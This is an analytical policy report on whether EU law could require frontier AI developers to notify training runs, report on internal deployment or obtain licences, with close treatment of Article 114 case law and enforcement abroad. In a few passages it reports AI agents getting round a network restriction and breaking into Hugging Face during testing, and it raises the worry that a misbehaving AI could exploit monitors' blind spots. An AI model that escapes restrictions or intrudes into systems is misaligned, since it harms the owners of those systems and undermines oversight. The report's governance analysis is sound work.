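A full report would be more sensitive than a notice about a training run, because it might reveal how much computation the company devotes to its research or which of its monitoring systems have blind spots. Charnock and colleagues add that publishing a jump in internal computation could push rivals to speed up their own automation.

One proposal divides the report into two layers, a general public summary and a confidential version for regulators or trusted evaluators. Describing how a company trains its models to behave well usually gives an attacker little help, but describing the design of a particular classifier or monitor might. Details of a model's relationship to public products need protection only until release, and companies can publish computation figures as proportions instead of totals.

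Delaney and colleagues would put all the material on insiders in a confidential annex, because a description of how the company vets staff and controls access would help someone get round those controls. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might get hold of the published material, so companies should consider that when deciding what to redact.

California exempts the filings in full from its public-records law, and New York does the same, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 2028 New York's office must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the summaries on internal use may never reach the public in any form. Full secrecy would be a mistake in the EU, where outside researchers have found many of the faults in existing safety practice. A short public summary, which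 companies such as Anthropic already come close to producing, would let these researchers compare developers' claims. The most sensitive logs and test data could stay at the company, where officials could inspect them along with the security documents in a safety plan.

### Six months inside, then release

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has signed the Code of Practice and intends from the start to sell the model in the EU. Staff in California start using it on 1 January, and the company releases it on 30 June. The table shows what the AI Office would receive each month under present practice, under an EU copy of SB 53, and under a fuller duty modelled on the IAPS template.

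| Month | What happens | Present practice | Copy of SB 53 | Fuller duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Staff begin to use the model | Nothing new; the Office already has the estimate of computation and the company's general safety framework | Nothing new | Full report by mid-January on capabilities, safeguards and access |
| February | Agents gain permission to start training runs | Nothing new | Nothing new | Update within 14 days on the new permission |
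| March | Further training greatly improves the model's hacking skills | Nothing new | First summary, at the end of the month | Update within 14 days on the new skills |
| April | An agent gets round a network restriction; nobody suffers harm | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Report of the incident and a revised safety case within 14 days |
| May | Small weekly changes | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
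| June | The company releases the model | Detailed model report | Second summary | Detailed model report |

Under present practice, the company must assess the model's risks during these months, at least if the Commission is right that the upper-tier duties begin during training, but it doesn't have to send the results. If staff in Paris also used the model, the detailed report would be due earlier, when they gained access, under Pistillo's reading of Recital 97.

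A duty copied from SB 53 would improve on this only slightly. The Office would wait three months for a summary, which might mention the hacking skills only in general terms, and the second summary would arrive when the first customers got access. Six months is also a long period of internal use. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. If a company used a model internally from mid-April to the end of May, then released it, and filed its summaries at the end of March and June, the Office would first read about the internal use after release.

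The fuller duty would produce four filings before release rather than monthly ones, with the first due within two weeks. A stricter version could require the first filing before staff gain access. Anthropic already held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use, so there may be something to file on the first day.

If the company decides in June not to release the model, the detailed report is never due, and the June entry under present practice disappears. The rule copied from SB 53 would then be considerably more useful, because the company would keep submitting summaries every three months for as long as it used the model.

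## Does the EU's power over the internal market extend to models that are not for sale?

The EU's power to legislate is least certain for models that never reach customers, which are also the models for which reports on internal use would be most valuable. The EU may act only where the member states have given it power in the treaties, a rule known as the principle of conferral. According to *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, an article on EU rules for digital finance, the treaties contain no digital competence. The EU has therefore had to base its digital laws on powers meant for other things, nearly always Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU.

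Article 114 lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. The internal market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. *Licence to Regulate* (Engel, 2025) argues that this power has become the default for harmonising digital rules, and that the Commission may prefer it for pragmatic reasons. One is that a law under Article 114 needs a qualified majority of governments, while some other legal bases require unanimity.

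The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which Braun and Harasimiuk's *AI Act* calls its "natural legal basis". The Council's lawyers examined whether the proposed Act also needed a legal basis in police cooperation. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis is not justified* quotes their conclusion that the Act's main objective was to improve the internal market, and that any link with the EU's security and justice policies was indirect and incidental. But the duties in the law they assessed mostly begin with a sale. Whether Article 114 can also support duties for a model that nobody sells depends on the limits the Court of Justice has placed on its use, chiefly in four judgments.

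### What the Court requires of an internal-market law

In 1998 the EU banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany challenged the ban, and the Court annulled it in October 2000. CVCE, an online archive on European integration, reproduces the judgment. The judges held that Article 100a, the predecessor of Article 114, gives the EU no general power to regulate the market. A law must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for the internal market, and the Court checks whether it does. A mere difference between national laws is not enough to justify a law, because the Court would then have almost nothing to review.

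One way to pass this test is to remove obstacles to trade between member states. If the obstacles don't exist yet, they must be likely, and the law must be designed to prevent them. The Court thought the EU could have banned tobacco advertisements in magazines, because magazines cross borders and national advertising rules were getting stricter. But the directive banned advertising on posters, parasols and ashtrays too, which did nothing for trade in those products. The directive also did not guarantee that magazines complying with it could circulate freely, since member states could still impose stricter rules.

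The EU can also use its internal market power to remove distortions of competition, but these must be appreciable. Nearly every difference between national laws affects competition, so without this condition the EU's powers would be almost unlimited. When the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the tobacco advertising directive, it found that the advantage to advertising agencies in countries with lenient rules was too remote, unlike differences in production costs. According to the Court's *The Court annuls the directive on the advertising and sponsorship of tobacco* (2000), sponsorship was a stronger case because some sports events had moved to countries with looser rules, which could have justified a partial ban.

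The most relevant ruling for models that are not for sale is *The Queen v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), usually known as *British American Tobacco*, from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A 2001 directive limited the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarettes and barred EU factories from making stronger ones, even for export. The Court conceded that the manufacturing ban did not directly improve the internal market, but upheld it because cigarettes made for export could be brought back illegally and undermine the limits on sale.

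The evidence for that risk was thin. Germany argued that smuggled cigarettes came almost exclusively from factories outside the EU. The Court admitted that nobody could precisely measure the illegal trade in EU-made cigarettes, and that smugglers mainly wanted to avoid tax. But the Court considered it enough that the cigarette market is prone to fraud and that allowing the manufacture would probably increase the risk. By contrast, it interpreted the directive's ban on words such as "light" on packets as covering only cigarettes sold in the EU, because misleading packets did not necessarily pose the same risk and the legislature had not expressly extended the ban to exports.

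In the *Vodafone* case, four mobile operators challenged the EU's price caps on roaming calls. *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows that the EU can legislate before national laws diverge. Consumers paid an average of €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of the wholesale service. Public authorities and consumer groups saw this as a persistent problem, and member states were under pressure to act. The Court accepted that differing national measures were likely and could have seriously distorted competition.

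The most recent of the four judgments, *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019), concerns firearms. After terrorist attacks, the EU tightened its firearms directive in 2017 and banned civilians from owning certain semi-automatic weapons. The Czech Republic, supported by Hungary and Poland, argued that the real purpose was to fight crime, an area where the treaties exclude harmonisation. The Court rejected the challenge. It held that it had to consider an amending law together with the law it amends, and that once a law has removed obstacles to trade, the legislature may adapt it to new circumstances. Otherwise the EU would be unable to make some changes by amending a law that it could make by repealing the law and adopting a new one. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advises the Court, had reached the same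 result. According to the Court's summary of her opinion (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019), the directive affected crime prevention but did not harmonise it in any material sense.

Taken together, the judgments set these conditions:

- National rules must obstruct trade or appreciably distort competition, or be likely to.
- The EU law must genuinely aim to solve that problem and must contribute to solving it.
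- The law may include a rule that does nothing for trade itself if the rule stops people from circumventing the parts that do.
- Safety may be the decisive reason for the content of the law, but only if the law meets the market conditions.

### Are differing national rules likely?

None of these cases concerned AI, so applying them to training runs and internal models is a matter of inference, not settled law.

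The main weakness in the case for new duties is that no member state seems to have, or to be preparing, rules on frontier training or internal use. Italy adopted a general AI law in September 2025, but it covers areas such as healthcare, employment and deepfakes. In *Vodafone*, the member states themselves were under pressure to act. The open letter of November 2026, by contrast, asked EU leaders for better enforcement of EU rules, not for national laws.

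The United States is a partial counterexample. California and New York adopted their laws on frontier models within months of each other, so states within one large market can legislate separately and quickly. But there was no comparable federal law at the time, while the EU already has the AI Act.

That Act also makes national rules less likely by design. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers and leaves member states very little room to add others. He is writing mainly about high-risk systems, but his general point is that EU law now "occupies the field". The better the Act prevents differing national rules, the harder it is to show that they are likely, so the EU might seem to lose its power to change the Act.

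The best argument for the EU's power is probably the one in *British American Tobacco*. The EU had already set complete rules on tar, so member states could no longer make their own. The Court reasoned that the EU must therefore be free to amend its rules, since nobody else could respond to new health concerns. The firearms judgment repeats the principle. By this reasoning, an amendment to the AI Act should not need evidence of a new wave of national laws, at least if it adapts what the Act already does.

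The main reply is that adapting a law differs from extending it. In both cases the EU tightened rules on goods that the earlier law already covered. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, by contrast, excludes research, testing and development before release, so a duty for a model that will never be released would regulate something the legislature chose to leave out. In the firearms case, Poland warned that without this distinction the original legal basis could support any amendment. The Court did not hold that it could, but examined the purpose and content of the new rules and found that they only adjusted an existing balance between the free movement of weapons and public safety. Its point about repealing and replacing a law supports an extension only if a completely new AI Act with the same duties could itself rest on Article 114.

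Supporters can answer that the AI Act already covers some systems that are not for sale. A company that builds its own software to rank job applicants, and uses it only for its own recruitment in the EU, puts a system into service and has to comply. The European Union (2024) justified the Act partly by the risk that countries would set different rules for operators that "develop, import or use" AI systems, so its market rationale already included development and use. The firearms directive similarly covers owning a weapon as well as trading in it. Still, recruitment software and rifles are the kinds of product that people trade across borders. An unreleased research model may have no equivalent on any market, and the free-movement argument is weaker when nobody intends to move the model between countries.

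### Could internal models undermine the rules on sales?

Under *British American Tobacco*, the EU may also regulate something that never reaches its market if this stops companies or criminals from getting round the rules for things that do. One can infer four ways in which unreleased models might help them do so.

Distillation is the clearest example of how a model that is not for sale can affect the internal market. A company that keeps a very large model and sells only a smaller one trained with its help may not have to give notice of either. The systemic-risk threshold for models on the market would then lose much of its effect.

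A company can also use an unreleased model to write software or design drugs and sell only the results. Those customers would get much of the benefit of a powerful model, but the provider's duties under Articles 53 and 55 might never begin. Recital 97 partly addresses this problem by treating some internal uses as placing the model on the market, but its legal force is in doubt.

In a milder form of avoidance, a company can delay its notice by leaving open whether it will sell the model.

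The nearest equivalent to smuggled cigarettes is a stolen model. If thieves copied the weights of an unreleased model and distributed them, people in the EU could use a model that no provider had assessed under the Act. This risk is a much better argument for security requirements than for a notice about computation, which would not prevent theft.

The Court did not demand much evidence in 2002, so some of these arguments could succeed without proof that circumvention is common. But none of them covers the event that made the debate urgent, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any model having been released or any sales rule avoided. The main safety argument for earlier supervision would therefore not establish the EU's power. The legislature could rely on the July incidents when deciding how strict a duty should be, since safety may be a decisive factor, but it would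 need other grounds to show a link with the market.

The Court's treatment of the word "light" also suggests that the legislature should justify each duty separately. If the law extended all of Chapter V to internal models because of distillation, a company could object that distillation justifies the notice but not, for example, a quarterly report on staff access.

### How the three proposals compare

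A duty to notify large training runs has the strongest legal case, because it would extend a duty that already exists and close the gaps that distillation and delay leave. The case is weakest for a developer that sells nothing in the EU and never plans to, since it has no market rules to circumvent. The EU would therefore have a stronger case if it limited the duty to developers with some connection to its market.

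Reports on internal deployment are harder to justify under the EU's internal market power because they would concern how a company works, and most of their content would have no direct bearing on any product. Supporters would have to argue that internal use is a stage in making the next model for sale or a way of providing services to customers. Both arguments are plausible for OpenAI or Google. A report on how internal models contribute to released ones would fit the market rationale better than a report only on the danger of an accident, even though authorities may care more about the accident.

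The best argument for using the EU's internal market power to require licences rests on production costs. If one member state made developers wait 30 days for a permit with their chips idle, a 60-day training run there would cost 50% more. This is the kind of difference in production costs that the Court called appreciable. Permits could also obstruct trade in computing power, for example if a German developer wanted to rent chips in Finland and each country had its own conditions for training. A national duty to send a short notice would have no comparable effect, since the paperwork might take a few days of staff time.

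The EU could most easily justify harmonising licences if member states had them, but none seems to be planning any. In the tobacco advertising case, the Court criticised the EU for taking a restriction that existed in some countries and extending it to all of them. That objection would be stronger against an EU licence introduced when no country requires one. The law could reduce the risk by guaranteeing that a developer with an EU licence may train anywhere in the EU, and by barring member states from adding their own conditions. The Court relied on a similar guarantee when it upheld the cigarette directive.

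The AI Office's role might also be disputed. In *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality*, Schrepel and de Boiscuillé (2026) question whether the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms and also rests on Article 114, is legally valid given how the Commission enforces it. If the AI Office decided who may train a model for each training run, it would invite similar criticism, because it would be exercising its own judgement instead of harmonising national rules. However, the Court allowed something close to this in 2014, when it upheld an EU agency's emergency power under Article 114 to ban short selling (betting that the price of a share will fall).

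Some scholars think the limits of Article 114 are loosening more generally. Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, describes a shift from facilitating a common market to building a regulated one that includes public-interest goals such as fundamental rights. If the Court agrees, it would probably readily accept notices and many internal reports. The record since 2000 points in this direction, because the Court upheld the EU law in all three later cases. But in each case the EU could point to a traded product or service.

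### How the EU regulates other activities before a sale

The EU already regulates several activities that happen before a sale or without one. The table gives each law's legal basis. Older laws cite earlier treaty article numbers, which correspond to today's articles.

| Law | Activity it covers before or without a sale | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2009/41 on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms | Work in closed laboratories and factories; users notify the authorities, and the riskiest work needs consent | Environment (Article 192) |
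| Directive 2001/18 on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms | Experimental field trials, which need consent, as well as sale | Internal market (Article 114) |
| Directive 2010/63 on animals used for scientific purposes | Experiments, including basic research; each project needs authorisation | Internal market |
| Regulation 536/2014 on clinical trials | Trials of medicines on people, including trials by universities; each needs authorisation | Internal market and public health (Article 168) |
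| REACH, Regulation 1907/2006 on chemicals | Manufacture of a substance from one tonne a year; the maker must register it | Internal market |
| Seveso III, Directive 2012/18 on major accidents | Sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities; operators notify the authorities, and the larger sites file a safety report | Environment |
| NIS2, Directive 2022/2555 on cybersecurity | Security and incident reporting at organisations in important sectors | Internal market |

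A sale is clearly not essential, since five of the seven laws rest wholly or partly on Article 114, the EU's internal market power. Several also require permission in advance, so the EU has used this power before to demand something like a licence.

The two laws on genetic modification are the most useful comparison. The EU adopted the original versions on the same day in April 1990 but on different legal bases. The law on contained use, meaning work behind physical barriers, was based on environmental policy, while the law on release into the open, including field trials, was based on the internal market. The French government cited the release directive in the tobacco advertising case as an example of an internal-market law that also protects health. A training run or a sealed test of an unreleased model resembles contained use, and giving the model to customers resembles release, so the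 comparison weakens the case for using Article 114 for internal models.

The directive on animal experiments supports their case better. It covers basic research that may never produce anything for sale, and the EU justified it partly by the risk that differing national standards would hinder trade in products whose development involves animal tests. The same reasoning could cover training as a step towards AI products. But some member states had adopted stricter rules on animals than others, and nothing similar has happened with training runs.

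REACH has an even closer parallel to a model that a company uses only to build its successor. If a factory makes a chemical and converts it into another on the same site, the first chemical never leaves, but the company must still register it if it makes at least one tonne a year. This registration requires less information than one for a product. REACH also lets companies make substances for product research without a full registration for five years, provided they notify the EU's chemicals agency. Both rules show that an internal-market law can require a light notice for things that customers never receive. However, the rules belong to a system for substances that companies trade in large amounts, and the notices help make that system complete.

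Seveso III's requirements are the most similar to those in the proposals. It sets thresholds by quantity, has two tiers, and requires notice before a new site operates. Authorities must stop a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. The law aims to prevent accidents wherever they might happen, which is also the main reason for supervising internal AI. The EU based it on its environmental powers. The Court's case law on the environment fits this division between environmental and internal-market laws fairly well. In 1991 it held that a directive on waste from the titanium dioxide industry belonged under the internal-market power, because the directive also equalised the costs of competing producers. Two years later it left a general directive on waste under environmental policy, because the effects on the market were incidental.

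NIS2 complicates the pattern because it regulates how organisations protect themselves, not any particular product. The EU could justify it under its internal market power by pointing to differences in how member states had applied the earlier cybersecurity directive. NIS2 covers certain research organisations, defined as those whose main goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use, which might already include some AI laboratories in the EU. This makes it the best precedent for a duty to secure unreleased models and report break-ins, rather than a duty to describe everything that staff do with them.

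The pattern suggests that the EU uses Article 114 when an activity leads to something people trade, or when national rules already differ, and uses environmental powers when the danger comes from the activity itself. This is an inference from a small selection of laws. It is also limited as evidence because the Court held in 1988, in a case on hormones in livestock, that the practice of the institutions cannot override the treaties. A court would judge an AI law on its own aim and content, regardless of which powers the EU used to regulate chemicals.

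### Proportionality and subsidiarity

Even if the EU has the power to act, a measure must not go beyond what is necessary. The Court gives the legislature wide discretion in judging this. In the firearms case, it asked whether the measures were manifestly inappropriate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses the action of the Czech Republic*, 2019). The Commission had not prepared an impact assessment, but the Court found it sufficient that the legislature had numerous analyses and recommendations.

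A notice would almost certainly pass because it requires so little. A report on internal use would probably pass too if routine updates were short and the AI Office protected trade secrets. A requirement to file every quarter, regardless of the model's capabilities, would be harder to defend.

A licensing requirement would face serious objections, because the law could instead require early notice and give the Office power to intervene. In *British American Tobacco*, the Court accepted the manufacturing ban partly because stronger border controls would have been less effective at preventing the fraud. Supporters of licensing would need equivalent evidence that notices and inspections fail. The July incidents are not such evidence, because they occurred in testing and no authority had yet tried the milder measures.

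The Commission would also need to do more preparatory work than it did for the Omnibus. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for that law, relied on Article 114 because the original Act did. It had no impact assessment because the Commission considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. For an extension to training runs and internal deployment, the Commission could compare notices, reports and licences. The impact assessment for the original Act would be of little help, because the 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. In *Vodafone*, the Court took into account that the Commission had studied the alternatives exhaustively and that the price caps were temporary. An expiry date on a reporting duty might help the EU in the same way.

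Subsidiarity means that the EU should act only if member states cannot achieve the goal well enough themselves. The Court asks whether EU action can achieve it better and whether the action is no more intense than necessary. Subsidiarity is one of the easier conditions to meet, because a developer may have its staff in Paris, its chips in Finland and its customers everywhere, and 27 separate notices would provide less information than a single one. The Commission already has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V of the Act. National parliaments could still object within eight weeks of a proposal, and the Commission would have to review it if objections reached a third of their votes.

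### Freedom of business and research

The European Commission acknowledges that the AI Act already restricts the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of art and science, but considers these restrictions proportionate and limited to what is necessary. It would need to make a new assessment for duties at the training stage, where research is the main activity.

A company can claim the freedom to conduct a business whether or not it sells the model, but the Court lets the legislature limit that freedom for reasons of public interest. A duty to notify barely restricts it, while a licence requirement would restrict it a great deal, particularly if the authority had no deadline or could refuse on vague grounds. A clear standard, a time limit and a right of appeal would therefore be legal requirements as well as good administration.

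The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be "free of constraint", though the law may limit this freedom if the limit is necessary and leaves the essence of the right intact. It is uncertain how much this would protect a commercial laboratory building its next product. A university training a very large model to study how such models learn would have a stronger claim. Few universities can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which reduces the problem, but a publicly funded European project might. The law could require such a project to send a notice but exempt it from fuller reports.

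EU law already requires prior permission for animal experiments and clinical trials, so requiring it for research is not unlawful in itself. In those cases the authority can identify the animals or patients that the experiment may harm. A licensing authority for AI would have to base a refusal on a harm that might occur later and that experts might still dispute. It is harder to show that a refusal is necessary when the danger is less certain.

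Reports on misconduct also raise the issue of self-incrimination. Under the Court's 1989 judgment in *Orkem*, the Commission can require a company to supply facts and documents, but not to answer questions in a way that admits a breach of the law. A duty to report that an agent got round a network restriction should be compatible with this, but a question such as "Which of your obligations did you break?" would not be.

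### Could the EU use another legal basis?

Article 352 lets the EU act when it needs to do so to achieve an objective of the treaties but has no specific power. In principle it could cover models that are not for sale, and it would not require a link with trade. However, all 27 governments must agree and the European Parliament must consent. Germany's government may vote in favour only after the German parliament has passed a law allowing it. Article 352 also can't be used to harmonise laws where the treaties rule harmonisation out, so a measure presented as crime prevention would fail under it too.

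Article 192, the environmental power, normally requires only a qualified majority, and Seveso III, which is based on it, imposes strict duties on dangerous sites. Environmental policy also includes the protection of human health. The EU could perhaps use Article 192 for a narrow rule on models that help people design pathogens or that control hazardous plants. A general duty for frontier models would be difficult to fit under it, because the feared harms include hacking, fraud and loss of control over AI, most of which are unrelated to the environment. A rule on the electricity and water that large training runs consume would fit easily, but it would not address safety.

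The EU's powers over civil protection are weaker still. Article 196 lets it support and coordinate member states' preparations for disasters, but rules out harmonising their laws. The EU could use the article to pay for exercises that simulate a serious AI incident, or to help national authorities share warnings, but not to oblige a company to report anything. The same limit applies to industrial policy, as Gill-Pedro points out, so the AI Act's aim of promoting trustworthy AI can't give the EU that power either.

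The Euratom Treaty of 1957, written specifically for nuclear energy, requires companies to tell the Commission about certain new installations at least three months before they sign the first supply contracts or begin the work. Nobody has to show that an installation affects trade between member states, because the treaty itself contains the duty. A similar treaty provision for AI would settle the question of competence, but every member state would have to ratify it, which would take years even if all of them wanted it.

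Member states remain solely responsible for national security under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an amendment would have to respect the same boundary. The Court held in 2020 that a security purpose alone does not make EU law inapplicable, so a government could not block an ordinary commercial rule just by invoking security. But it could try to use its responsibility for security to require its own notices from laboratories or data centres on its territory. Such a rule in France would reach developers in Paris but miss most of the largest training runs, which take place in the United States. If several governments adopted differing rules, they would give the EU the evidence of diverging national laws that it now lacks for a measure under Article 114.

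## Could the new duties be tied to companies that already sell AI in Europe?

Developers train and first use most frontier models in the United States and China, so a rule limited to training runs or staff in the EU would miss nearly all of them. But most leading developers also sell something in Europe. A law could therefore require any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to submit notices and reports for all its frontier models, including those it never releases. This would also give the duties some of the connection with trade that Article 114 requires. Nobody seems to have published a detailed version of this design for the EU, though most of its parts have precedents.

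### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, develop the underlying idea for American law. They propose that a statute cover developers based on the kind of company they are rather than the properties of any one model. For example, it could cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on research into general AI in the previous calendar year or plan to do so in the current one. They leave open how strict the duties should be.

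One of their reasons is that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which does better at many tasks when it has more time to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training would almost certainly have stayed below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's vetoed bill.

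Some dangers also don't come from a single model. A company might let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might have one model that can do a lot without human help but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge, with the danger coming from using them together.

Regulating the company also makes it unnecessary to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The company would report regularly on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using, and would report separately on any big decision between those regular reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with financial supervision. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, while a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after shipping it.

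The AI Act applies model by model, so a company that sells five general-purpose models in the EU and keeps three others for internal use has clear duties under Chapter V only for the five. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, shares the doubts about training computation as a measure of risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the Act's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The growing number of models would matter less if the duties applied to the company, because one report could cover ten models.

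*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions against thresholds based on a developer's size because small developers can build influential and risky models, and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The EU could avoid much of this problem by using sales to decide which companies are covered and computation to decide which of their models count, so that a developer that spends little but sells in Europe would also be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar combination, in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law.

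The nearest European equivalent is the Digital Markets Act. The Commission designates large platform companies as "gatekeepers", based mainly on their turnover, market value and number of users. Most of their duties concern particular services, such as app stores, but they must also tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of other digital businesses, even when a deal is too small for merger control. So EU law already requires some companies to report on activities outside the services that brought them under the law.

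### When EU law reaches conduct abroad

A duty to report on a model that stays in California would go further than the current Act, and international law requires a sufficient link between the EU and the conduct it regulates.

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for rebates and payments meant to shut its rival AMD out of the market for computer processors. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over its agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese manufacturer, which concerned processors for delivery in China.

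The Court accepted two grounds for jurisdiction. The first is that a company put its conduct into practice in the EU, wherever it made the decision. The Court had explained in 1988 that companies could otherwise avoid the competition rules by making their agreements elsewhere. The second is that conduct abroad will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. According to Competition Bulletin (2017), this was the first time the Court of Justice had recognised the effects test, although the lower EU court had already used it.

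In applying the effects test, the Court held that probable effects are enough to meet the foreseeability requirement. It also refused to consider Intel's agreements with Lenovo separately, because they were part of a strategy to keep AMD out of the most important sales channels, including those in Europe. Intel's conduct had to be "viewed as a whole", because dividing it up might let parts of it escape EU law. A lower court later annulled the fine for other reasons, but the ruling on jurisdiction stands.

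The proposed design relies mainly on conduct in the EU, namely the company's sales there. A developer could object that selling a chatbot in Berlin has nothing to do with training another model in Texas. The best answer is that the two are often parts of one operation, since the unreleased model may write the chatbot's code, generate its training data or check its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a weakness in one of a developer's models or processes can compromise the others, so the AI Office would also learn something about the product from a report on the internal model.

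This argument borrows the idea of viewing conduct as a whole from a case about Intel's deliberate strategy against a competitor in Europe, whereas a company that builds a research model may have no plans for Europe at all. Two other judgments suggest where the limit lies. In 2011 the Court upheld an EU law that made airlines account for the emissions of entire flights to and from EU airports, including the part over the ocean. In 2016 it held that the EU can ban the sale of cosmetics if a company relies on animal tests done abroad to prove their safety. In both cases the conduct abroad was closely connected with something that entered the EU. That supports requiring reports on models that help build or run European products, but gives less support for requiring them on an isolated research model.

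The effects test might justify an order against a developer that sells nothing in Europe after one of its agents has broken into European computers. It is a poor basis for requiring routine reports from such developers, because training a model doesn't by itself foreseeably cause immediate and substantial harm in Europe. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that such harm is possible, but OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated, so it may not have foreseen it.

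### Three invented companies

All three companies in the table are American, have trained models above 10^25 FLOP that they don't intend to release, and have no staff in the EU.

| Company | Duties now for its unreleased models | Duties under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oakfield sells its older models in the EU and keeps its best one for its own research | No clear duties | Notices and reports for all its frontier models |
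| Penrose sells only outside the EU and blocks European users | No clear duties | None |
| Tilbury develops models in America, and its Irish subsidiary sells some of them in the EU | No clear duties | The same as Oakfield, but only if the law treats parent and subsidiary as one company |

The design fits Oakfield best, because the company can't avoid the duties by holding back its newest model from Europe. The duties depend on the older models it already sells there.

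Penrose is outside the rule even if its unreleased model is as dangerous as Oakfield's. Some Europeans may bypass the block, but that alone shouldn't make Penrose a seller in the EU. Penrose might also stay outside the rule if an American customer built its model into a product and sold it in Europe. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the company that brings the model there counts as its provider. That would be the customer, which would have no unreleased frontier models to report. The output rule in Article 2(1)(c) might cover some of Penrose's systems, but it is unclear whether it covers its models.

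A laboratory that sells nothing anywhere would also escape the new duties. When Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, began in 2024, it said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that kept to such a plan could train very powerful models for years before selling anything.

Tilbury shows why the definition of "company" matters. If the duty applied only to the legal entity that makes the sale, the Irish subsidiary could truthfully report that it had no unreleased models. Spending thresholds have the same weakness. A group could spend $2.4 billion on research through three subsidiaries, each spending $800 million, and none would exceed a $1 billion limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already disregards such arrangements, for example through common-control tests in banking. They add that evasion would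 be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. EU competition law likewise treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking, and the Digital Markets Act uses the same concept.

That definition would not settle every case. Tilbury could license an older model to an independent European company, which would sell it under its own brand. To cover this, the law would have to treat the licence as a sale by Tilbury. It would be harder to cover a research company that shares Tilbury's investors but Tilbury doesn't control.

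### Enforcement against a company with no staff in the EU

The EU representative that Oakfield needs under Article 54 keeps the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's requests, and must end the arrangement if it believes Oakfield is breaking the rules. This gives the Office someone to contact, but the representative may know only what Oakfield chooses to tell it about its internal models.

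The Commission can fine Oakfield, and national authorities can enforce the fine against its assets in the EU. American courts generally don't enforce foreign penalties, so the strength of the threat depends on how much Oakfield values its European business. Suppose its worldwide turnover is €20 billion, which makes the highest fine €600 million. Oakfield would probably pay and stay if it made a yearly profit of €500 million in Europe, but it would do better to leave if that profit were €20 million.

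European regulators lacked that leverage over Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, noting that earlier fines had not changed its conduct. Authorities in France, Italy and Greece had already fined the company. Clearview replied to the Dutch fine that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

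Authorities can also act through companies that do have a presence in Europe, such as app stores, cloud providers and payment firms. But cutting off a product is a drastic response when its developer has failed to file a report on a different model.

The EU's 2022 law on digital resilience in finance offers a stronger model. If the EU designates a foreign technology supplier as critical, financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Supervisors may inspect its premises abroad only if the supplier agrees and the foreign authority doesn't object. A similar rule for the largest AI developers would give the Office a company to deal with in Europe. But the evidence about internal models would still be in America, and the Office would need the developer's cooperation to check it.

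### Would companies keep their models out of Europe?

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, studied 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, a Croatian article on the study by tportal, reports that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld at least 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, and the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late.

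Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle. The AI Act was too recent for the study to show its effect, so the figures support the general claim that companies hold products back because of EU rules, but they can't be used to predict the effect of this particular duty. Companies' explanations may also be unreliable. PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act when it withheld its new assistant from European iPhones and iPads. The article suggests that Apple was really concerned about losing users to rival assistants, and notes that the assistant wouldn't launch in China either.

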